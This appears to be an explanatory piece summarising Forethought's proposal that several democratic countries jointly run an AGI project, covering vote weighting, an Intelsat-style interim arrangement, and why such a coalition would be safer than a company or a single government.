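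Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a small example of what nationalisation would take away. The company could refuse to let the government use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans because it was a separate organisation with its own lawyers and other customers. A government laboratory director who refused would lose the job. Having several private companies limits the state's power over its citizens, while the state limits the companies' power over everyone, so merging them would remove both restraints.

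Forethought proposes that several democratic countries run the project together, so that if one government became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. It does not favour including every country. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join. Forethought also thinks most of the benefit comes from avoiding a single ruler. Going from one person in charge to 100 million multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while going from several hundred million to the whole world multiplies it by only about ten.

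Members' votes would be weighted by size and then fixed. If votes changed with population, a country could take over by creating vast numbers of digital citizens, if the law ever recognised them. If every country had one vote, around 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States, so the United States would never agree to join. However, fixed votes could become very unfair as populations changed. Countries outside the coalition would receive large benefits and credible promises that it would respect their sovereignty, because otherwise they might steal the model or attack the project before it was finished.

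Forethought proposes that the first arrangement be temporary, as it was for Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. Governments set up Intelsat under interim rules in 1964, and its permanent agreement took effect in 1973. An AGI project might not have nine years, but it could start with simple rules and leave the harder questions until its members had better advice, including from AI.

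A coalition like this would be safer than either a company or a single government, but it is the least likely of the three to exist in time. The United States leads in AI and would have to share control of its most important technology with countries that have little to offer in return except chipmaking equipment and legitimacy. If governments wait until a private company frightens them, Forethought expects the company's government to step in alone and in a hurry.
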